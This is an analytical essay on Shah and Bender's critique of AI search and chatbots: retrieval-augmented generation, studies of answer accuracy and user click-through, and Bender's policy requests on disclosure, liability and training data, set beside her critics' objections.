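Four choices with two options each give 16 combinations, which Belkin and colleagues called information-seeking strategies. People switch between these strategies during a single task. Someone buying a mattress may begin by scanning a shop's website with no clear idea of what matters, hoping to recognize something suitable. After learning what mattresses cost and how they differ, the shopper can specify a size and price. Only the mode of retrieval has changed, from recognizing to specifying, but the shopper now needs filters more than variety.

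One of the paper's main examples is a tenant who asks, "Who can help me avoid being evicted?" The relevant pages come from state and local governments, religious and secular charities, and predatory companies. The tenant is scanning to learn, and who published each page matters as much as what it says. A list of search results shows that several kinds of help exist, but a language model might blend any of these pages into one paragraph with a link or two, and the tenant would not see the range.

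The other example is the query "What is the number of a 24-hour advice nurse?" In the United States, the right number depends on the caller's insurance plan or hospital. A librarian would probably know this and ask which one the caller has. A search engine would at least show which organization each number belongs to. Shah and Bender expected a language model to produce text in the format of a phone number, because many web pages tell "you" to call at any hour without explaining who "you" refers to. They wrote that matching the librarian would take "science-fiction level advances in technology".

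The second example is real, but it didn't involve a chatbot. In March 2020 a friend of Bender's needed medical advice and was afraid of catching COVID-19 in an emergency room. Bender told UW News (2022) that she searched Google, saw extracts from several websites and forwarded a number for the University of Washington. After a long hold, the friend reached a nurse who could not help because the friend had the wrong insurance. Bender blamed the extracts and thought that plain links would have made the different plans obvious. But she had several sources in front of her and is an expert on this problem, which suggests that people can miss what matters even when they see a range of results.

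Shah and Bender matched 20 common search intentions to the framework's 16 strategies, using what they called their own subjective interpretation. All 20 fell under just five strategies, and the paper discusses those five. Shah nevertheless told UW News that a language model could handle "maybe a couple" of the 16 situations and would be bad at the rest.

### How an answer narrows the search

From these cases, Shah and Bender identified three ways a single answer restricts the user. First, it can sound too authoritative, because an answer implies that the matter is closed. In 2021 Google answered the question "What is the ugliest language in India?" with Kannada, which tens of millions of people speak. A person would have asked what the question meant. Linguists who study conversation note that answering a question without challenging its assumptions amounts to accepting them.

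An answer can also hide the range of sources, as in the eviction case. Google's researchers had suggested presenting both sides of controversial topics, but Shah and Bender replied that people can know two views exist without knowing how well supported each is. Finally, an answer may be untrue and lead the user into a fruitless search.

They expected companies to build these systems anyway, so they proposed guardrails. They said companies should tell users about a system's limitations, sources, training data and likely biases, and about the commercial interests that shape its results. The guardrails also included explaining how people can seek redress when a system repeats a bias.

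Shah and Bender proposed a search system, or a set of connected tools, that supports all 16 strategies and lets people move between them. It would keep track of earlier steps, accept images and gestures as well as words, display its sources prominently and help users get better at judging them. They wrote that existing search engines did not meet these criteria either, partly because advertising shapes what people see. Current chatbots meet some of the criteria better than the search engines of 2022 did, since they can continue a conversation and accept photographs, but they do much less to help users get better at judging sources.

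### Retrieval-augmented generation

Companies kept the index and added a language model, a design called retrieval-augmented generation, instead of building the single model that Google's researchers had imagined. The system turns the user's question into one or more search queries and fetches pages that match. It then adds passages from those pages to the model's input, and the model writes an answer, usually with links. The answer can include new information without the model being retrained, and the user can open the pages.

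Shah and Bender took account of this change in *Envisioning Information Access Systems* (2024). They accepted that language models can help inside a search engine, for example by rephrasing a query so that it matches more pages, because users still see the original documents. They also accepted that retrieval might improve accuracy and make sources easier to trace, but they saw a high risk of false or misleading answers. They thought showing the source pages would reduce the risk "somewhat", and that user studies would be needed to find out how often people would open them.

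Their best example of the remaining risk is a 2021 Google search extract on how to help someone having a seizure. The University of Utah's page had a list headed "Do not:". Google's software copied the list without the heading, so it presented dangerous actions as advice. *Risks of using “generative AI” for information access* (Bender, 2024) uses the case to show that the problem is not just "garbage in, garbage out", since the source was reliable and every action on the list came from it.

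The 2024 paper also put more emphasis on friction, the small effort of choosing a query, comparing results and opening pages. Shah and Bender argued that some of this friction, which companies try to remove, helps people learn and notice mistakes. They also described the web as an ecosystem that synthetic text and images can pollute. Bender had shared a picture of a baby peacock on Facebook before friends told her it was fake. When she searched for what the chicks really look like, similar fakes were prominent in Google's image results.

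They set four conditions for beneficial use. Only the form of the language should matter, not the content; fluent output should not mislead anyone; someone should be able to filter out biased and hateful material; and developers should have built the model without stolen data, exploited workers or wasted energy and water. The first condition rules out nearly every search for information. Their own examples suggest a more useful test, which is whether the user can check the output quickly. They thought language models might suit programming questions and half-remembered film titles, where the user can run the code or look up the title.

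Retrieval also undermines the prediction about the nurse. Consumer chatbots can now routinely search the web, explain that the number depends on the user's insurance and ask who the insurer is, so the "science-fiction" remark was wrong within a few years. Shah's estimate of "maybe a couple" of strategies also looks too low, because the same chatbots can compare mattresses against a buyer's criteria or sort housing charities by type. The objection about hidden sources still applies, but less strongly. A tenant can ask for every kind of help available, but has to know that there are several kinds, and the system still chooses which pages to use.

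### How accurate the answers are

*News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), one of the largest international tests of AI answers about news, found significant problems in almost half of the answers. The European Broadcasting Union and the BBC ran the study with 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries. In May and June 2025, they asked the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity 30 real audience questions. Journalists rated 2,709 answers without knowing which assistant had produced each one. A problem counted as significant if it could materially affect the answer, for instance by misleading a reader.

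By that standard, the EBU reported, 45 percent of answers had at least one significant problem. Sourcing problems were the most common (31 percent), followed by problems with accuracy (20 percent) and missing context (14 percent). The sourcing problems included links to pages that did not support the claim. Shah and Bender had predicted this weak connection between text and source, and Metzler and colleagues had also warned that a system that writes first and cites afterwards might produce mismatched references.

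Results varied widely by product and subject. Gemini had significant sourcing problems in 72 percent of its answers, compared with 24 percent for ChatGPT and 15 percent for each of the other two, so it accounted for more than half of all such problems. Excluding sourcing, journalists found significant problems in 47 percent of answers about the Myanmar earthquake's death toll, which was still changing, and in 9 percent of answers about how many countries would host the 2026 World Cup.

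The assistants had improved since a similar BBC test a few months earlier. In the BBC's results, the share of answers with significant problems fell from 51 to 37 percent between the two rounds. But the assistants also refused just 17 of 3,113 questions, or 0.5 percent, compared with 3 percent in the BBC's first round. Their greater willingness to answer fits the complaint about false authority.

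The test has two important limitations. Every prompt asked the assistant to use a particular broadcaster's material where possible, which is not how most people search and may have caused some of the sourcing errors. Also, nobody put the same questions to people using an ordinary search engine, so the results cannot show that AI search is worse than ordinary search. Columbia Journalism Review's *AI Search Has a Citation Problem* (2025) supports the finding on sources. It compared eight AI search engines and found all of them bad at citing news. Advanced Television reports that in July 2026 the EBU was still using its 2025 figures, which describe models that companies have since replaced.

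A newer test did include search engines, and the chatbots did better than them at spotting foreign propaganda (Abu-Fadel, *AI chatbots beat search engines at spotting foreign propaganda, NPR test finds*, 2026). In August 2026 the American broadcaster NPR and NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, put 30 questions based on false claims from Russia, China and Iran to six chatbots and four search engines. One question asked why Ukraine had bombed a historic monastery in Kyiv that Russia had in fact shelled, and all six chatbots recognized that the claim was false.

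This is the same kind of trap as the question about India's ugliest language, and Bender had told UW News that language models "really can't" take issue with such questions. *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (Huo, 2026) reports that the chatbots mostly debunked the claims and were less likely than search engines to spread them uncritically. The AI summaries above search results did worse. Bender's objection therefore now applies more to those summaries than to chatbots.

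Other checks from 2026 had less favorable results. Full Fact (2026), a British fact-checking charity, found that several models repeated false claims both before and after it had published corrections. Reporters Without Borders found that chatbots gave users material from sanctioned Russian state outlets, according to Euronews' *AI serves up content from Russia's sanctioned state outlets, RSF finds* (2026). These results can all be true, because a chatbot may reject a well-known lie when the question contains it and still repeat a newer one, or cite an unreliable source on another topic.

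### What people click and learn

Links protect users only if they open them, and most do not. The Pew Research Center analyzed the browsing of 900 American adults in March 2025. When a Google results page had an AI summary, people clicked on an ordinary result in 8 percent of visits, compared with 15 percent when it had none. They clicked on a link inside the summary in 1 percent of visits. The summaries may not have caused the whole gap between 8 and 15 percent, because Pew compared different searches and Google may show summaries mainly for questions that need less reading. The 1 percent figure does not depend on that comparison. *Unreliable AI answers are 'good enough' for most users of platforms* (Reeves, 2026) reports that only one in four ChatGPT users say they click through to links.

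These figures largely settle the question that Shah and Bender left to user studies in 2024. They also support the worry in Bender's 2024 talk that publishers who lose readers will lose the income that pays for good information. The EBU notes that the Financial Times has reported a 25 to 30 percent fall in readers arriving from search. AI search depends on such publishers for the pages it retrieves.

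In *Effects of LLM-based Search on Decision Making* (2025), Sofia Eleni Spatharioti and colleagues at Microsoft Research asked people to compare products and randomly assigned them either a language-model search tool or a traditional search engine. Those with the language model finished sooner, typed fewer but more complex queries and enjoyed the experience more. Their decisions were about as accurate as the other group's when the tool's information was right, but when it was wrong, many relied on it anyway and made worse decisions.

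Conversation may help most in cases where ordinary search does poorly. *Envisioning Information Access Systems* describes a 2016 study in which 89 adults looked for health information. Among those who had trouble with such information, a third found a suitable clinical trial with help from a conversational program, and none did with the search engine alone. The result counts against any general preference for lists of links, although the program was not a modern chatbot.

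The best support for the conceptual objection comes from Shiri Melumad and Jin Ho Yun, who in 2025 published seven experiments with more than 10,000 participants. People learned about a practical subject, such as planting a vegetable garden, from either a language model's summary or web links, and then wrote advice for someone else. Those who used summaries felt they had learned less deeply. Their advice was shorter and less original, and readers were less inclined to follow it. This held even when both groups saw the same core facts, so errors in the summaries cannot explain it. Advice written straight after a search is an imperfect measure of learning, and the experiments do not show what people remember months later. Still, Shah and Bender had predicted this kind of loss before ChatGPT existed.

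Adding web links to the summaries did not solve the problem in Melumad and Yun's experiments. Spatharioti and colleagues had more success when they colored the parts of an answer that were more likely to be wrong. In that experiment, their second, people caught many more of the errors, and the coloring had little effect on most of the team's other measures.

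## What Bender asks of policymakers

Shah and Bender addressed their guardrails for search to the companies that build it. Bender has asked lawmakers for duties that companies could not decline. Her fullest list is in the *Written Testimony of Emily M. Bender* (2023), which she gave to two subcommittees of the US House science committee on October 18, 2023. She asked for rules and funding that would:

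- tell people when text or images are synthetic, and when automated pattern matching has played a part in a decision about them
- make companies disclose what data they trained a system on and how well it performs
- make clear which person or organization is accountable for harm from a system's output
- give recourse to people whom automated systems harm
- support humanities and social science research on how technology affects society

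Much of the list follows from one sentence in the testimony: "Computer programs are not the kind of thing that can take responsibility." Bender cites Joseph Weizenbaum, who built the chatbot ELIZA in the 1960s. When a person states something, others can ask for reasons and hold the person to it. ChatGPT's output, Bender told Congress, comes "without any commitment to its contents", yet readers automatically imagine someone who has made that commitment. The law therefore has to ensure that readers are told there is no speaker and that someone is held responsible for the output.

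Holding someone responsible for a chatbot's words does not depend on Bender's theory of meaning. An airline can be liable for what its staff tell passengers, even though the staff understand what they are saying. In Moffatt v. Air Canada (2024), a tribunal in British Columbia ordered the airline to compensate a passenger after its website chatbot misinformed him about bereavement fares. The airline had suggested that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. The tribunal rejected this without having to decide whether the chatbot understood anything.

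### Disclosure and the word "I"

Some people Bender strongly disagrees with also want companies to mark synthetic text. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with catastrophic risks, published an open letter asking AI labs to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The letter cited *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, but Bender and her co-authors rejected the letter on March 31. They did agree with its call for "provenance and watermarking systems" to help people tell real media from synthetic, according to Fox Business' *Tech experts slam letter calling for AI pause that cited their research*.

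Bender gave her reasons a few days later in an interview, Marketplace's *Do we have an AI hype problem?* (2023). She found it scary that nothing required companies to watermark or tag synthetic text. Stack Overflow, a site where programmers answer each other's questions, had banned ChatGPT's answers soon after the chatbot's release. Bender worried that as synthetic text spreads, people will find it harder to locate reliable sources and to trust the ones they find.

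She also wants companies to change how chatbots write. In an interview published by the Spanish newspaper El País on March 18, 2023, she said that chatbots should not speak in the first person and that it is a problem if they seem human. "I" normally refers to a speaker, and in her view a chatbot's text has no speaker. Bender and her coauthors had already called work on synthetic human behavior a "bright line" in ethical AI development in their 2021 paper.

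European and Californian law now cover much of the first request but little of the second. Article 50 of the EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires developers to make sure people know they are dealing with an AI system, unless this is obvious. Developers must also mark synthetic text, images, audio and video in a way software can detect. The act set August 2, 2026 as the starting date, but the European Commission later proposed giving existing systems more time to comply with the marking rule.

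Under Article 50, anyone who publishes AI-generated text to inform the public about matters of public interest must disclose that AI generated it, unless a person has reviewed it and someone holds editorial responsibility. This exception fits Bender's reasoning well because text that someone takes responsibility for has a speaker.

California's companion chatbot law, SB 243, took effect on January 1, 2026, and covers chatbots designed to meet users' social needs. Operators must tell users that the chatbot is not human if a reasonable person might think otherwise. They must repeat the reminder and suggest a break at least every three hours during a long conversation if they know the user is a minor. Users injured by a violation can sue.

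Neither law stops a chatbot from writing "I", and a notice may not be enough. Williams and Tobin-Miyaji (2026), in *A New Year's Resolution for Everyone*, point out that ELIZA's users became emotionally attached to it even though they knew it was a machine. Together with the four-week trial of warm chatbots, this suggests that Bender is right to want lawmakers to look at design as well as labels. But the pronoun may be the wrong target, because the evidence better supports a rule against chatbots that claim past experiences or show interest in a relationship.

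The argument for going beyond notices is strongest for children. In April 2026 Bender gave a radio interview about why British Columbia wanted to ban AI chatbots for young people. Her own writing on education goes well beyond labels. In November 2025 she published an essay titled "Chatbots Are Antithetical to Learning". Her list of talks, *Videos, Slides, Posters and Blogs*, includes a September 2025 UNESCO lecture in Paris on why education need not accept AI as inevitable.

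Two American policy organizations make similar arguments about language and responsibility. Brookings wants statutes to reserve the verb "decide" for people and institutions. EPIC, a privacy group whose page *Emily M. Bender* lists her among its people, has drafted a model bill that would make chatbot developers liable for harm from their products.

### Training data and public services

Bender asks for openness about training data. This extends the Bender Rule, under which researchers name the language of their dataset, to everything else in the dataset. In her testimony, she points to existing methods for documenting data, including data statements, which she helped develop. The AI Act has a weaker requirement that developers of general-purpose models publish a summary of the content they used for training.

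Secrecy also makes some claims hard to check. In August 2023 Bender and Alex Hanna, director of research at the Distributed AI Research Institute, published *AI Causes Real Harm. Let’s Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype* in Scientific American. They complained that nobody could test OpenAI's claim that its systems solve problems absent from their training data, because the company would not describe the data. Similarly, a city office can't tell whether a system works equally well for all its residents without knowing what went into the system and how well it performs for different groups.

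Recourse matters most when a government uses the software. Bender told Congress that automated systems can spread harm widely and are inflexible, while fair treatment requires discretion. A program that only checks for an applicant's papers can't make an exception if they burned in a fire, as a clerk could. She also warned about officials using automated systems to reduce social benefits, and about replacing good health care and education with synthetic text.

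Bender has since become more pointed about government use of AI. In May 2025 the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists published an excerpt from her book with Hanna, titled "Government officials are letting AI do their jobs. Badly." In June 2026 her newsletter with Hanna, Mystery AI Hype Theater 3000, ran the line "Will the LLM decide you need an ambulance?" in a piece about the use of AI in processing Seattle's 911 calls.

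*AI Use by the US Government Is Ballooning* (Sanders and Schneier, 2026) reports that in April 2026 the US government disclosed 3,611 active or planned uses of AI, 70 percent more than in the Biden administration's last list. It is unclear from the total alone how many of these affect decisions about people, and Bender's advice on terminology helps here. She told Congress to talk about automation instead of "artificial intelligence", a phrase that covers both police surveillance and camera software that focuses on faces. In her view, lawmakers should ask what a system automates, who benefits, whom it harms and which existing laws already apply. These questions are probably more useful to legislators than her 2026 replacement vocabulary, because they can help them decide which of the 3,611 uses need a rule.

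### Present harms before speculative ones

Bender also asks policymakers to deal with present harms first. In DAIR's *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots*, a reply to the pause letter, she and her three co-authors wrote that the harms of so-called AI are "real and present" and follow from what people and corporations do. They wanted regulators to focus on transparency, accountability and exploitative labor practices. "Ignoring active harms right now is a privilege that some of us don't have," said Margaret Mitchell, one of the co-authors, in Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*.

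In the testimony, Bender called talk of malevolent thinking machines a deflection, because it shifts blame to the technology for what people choose to do with it, and a distraction, because it draws attention to imaginary scenarios. She also told Marketplace that such talk was a sales technique, because saying a company's product might end the world implies that the product is very powerful.

In their article, Bender and Hanna want regulators to look at harms including wrongful arrests, deepfake pornography, wage theft by management software, and discrimination in housing and health care. They write that employers lay people off and then rehire them at lower pay to correct a machine's output. In December 2023, on their podcast episode *Congressional 'AI' Hearings Say More about Lawmakers*, they discussed Congress's alarm about catastrophe and its delay in passing data privacy laws.

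They also want policy to rest on research independent of the industry. They call much corporate work junk science, including "Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence", the Microsoft paper on GPT-4 that Bubeck led. They have good reason to object to results that nobody outside a company can reproduce. But distrusting all company research would rule out some of Bender's own best evidence, including the finding by Spatharioti and colleagues at Microsoft that people often follow an AI search tool when it is wrong.

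### *The AI Con* and its critics

Bender and Hanna developed these arguments in *The AI Con*, published in May 2025. A Tech Policy Press interviewer described the book's goal as making the public and decision makers resistant to AI hype. Its remedies rely less on Congress than those in the testimony did. According to GeekWire, the two recommend union contracts that let workers refuse synthetic media, such as the one screenwriters won after their 2023 strike. They also recommend making fun of exaggerated claims and practicing "strategic refusal", which means saying no when companies ask people to supply data or use these products.

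According to her list of talks, Congressman Mark DeSaulnier has cited the book, and she addressed a European Parliament committee in July 2025. Some lawmakers have therefore heard her, but the new disclosure rules are not evidence that she influenced them, because many people had asked for such rules, including in the pause letter.

Reviewers disagreed about the book. Ian Sinclair of the Morning Star, a left-wing British newspaper, praised a "lucid critique" in *Nothing remotely intelligent here*, while New Scientist called the book a "one-sided attempt to puncture the AI bubble" in a headline. Penguin's description of the book, in *The AI Con*, gives some support to New Scientist's view, since its answer to whether AI will replace all our jobs is "LOL". Bender does not seem to want more balance, as in August 2026 she urged readers to leave an "untenable, uncomfortable middle ground" for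 "firm 'AI' resistance" (Bender, 2026).

Bender's testimony lists seven kinds of harm and hardly any benefits, apart from uses such as the camera. That may suit a campaigner, but it makes her advice less complete. An official deciding whether to allow a chatbot in a clinic needs to compare it with what patients would otherwise get, which may be a long wait or no care.

In *Deflating “Hype” Won’t Save Us*, an essay in the magazine Liberal Currents, Hagen Blix and Ingeborg Glimmer criticize the focus on hype. They define hype as a promise that a tool can do something it can't, which makes calling a product hype a technical claim. But they see AI as a set of political projects, and for them the problem is whom the technology is useful to. A face-recognition system that stopped making mistakes would no longer be hype, but it would be even more useful to a government that wants to track its critics.

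This objection to the book's title is good, but it is weaker against Bender's requests. In her testimony, she asks who benefits from automation and condemns oppressive surveillance whether or not the software is accurate. Even so, critics who mostly tell the public that a product does not work will have trouble when it starts working, as has already happened with some of Bender's predictions.

Other critics worry that dismissing advanced AI as hype leaves society unprepared. Platformer's *The AI industry really should slow down a little* granted in 2023 that Bender's criticisms of the pause letter were worthwhile but sided with the letter because AI might develop faster than society could adapt. VentureBeat quotes Alondra Nelson, a former White House adviser, as saying that a policy group at the Institute for Advanced Study believes both present harms and uncertain future ones need urgent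 attention.

Events have favored these critics. Bender and Hanna wrote in 2023 that language models have no ability to reason, and a legislator who relied on that claim would have been badly surprised by what the models could do by 2026. The sales argument is also inconclusive. A letter asking labs to stop training bigger models is an unlikely way to sell them, and a warning can be true even if a company profits from it.

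Bender's point about deflection is better, because even dangerous systems are built and released by people, and a law can hold those people responsible without blaming the software. But liability applies only after the harm is done, and a large enough disaster would cost more than a company could pay. Her five requests would make companies report how well a system performs, but would not let anyone stop its release if the results were alarming.
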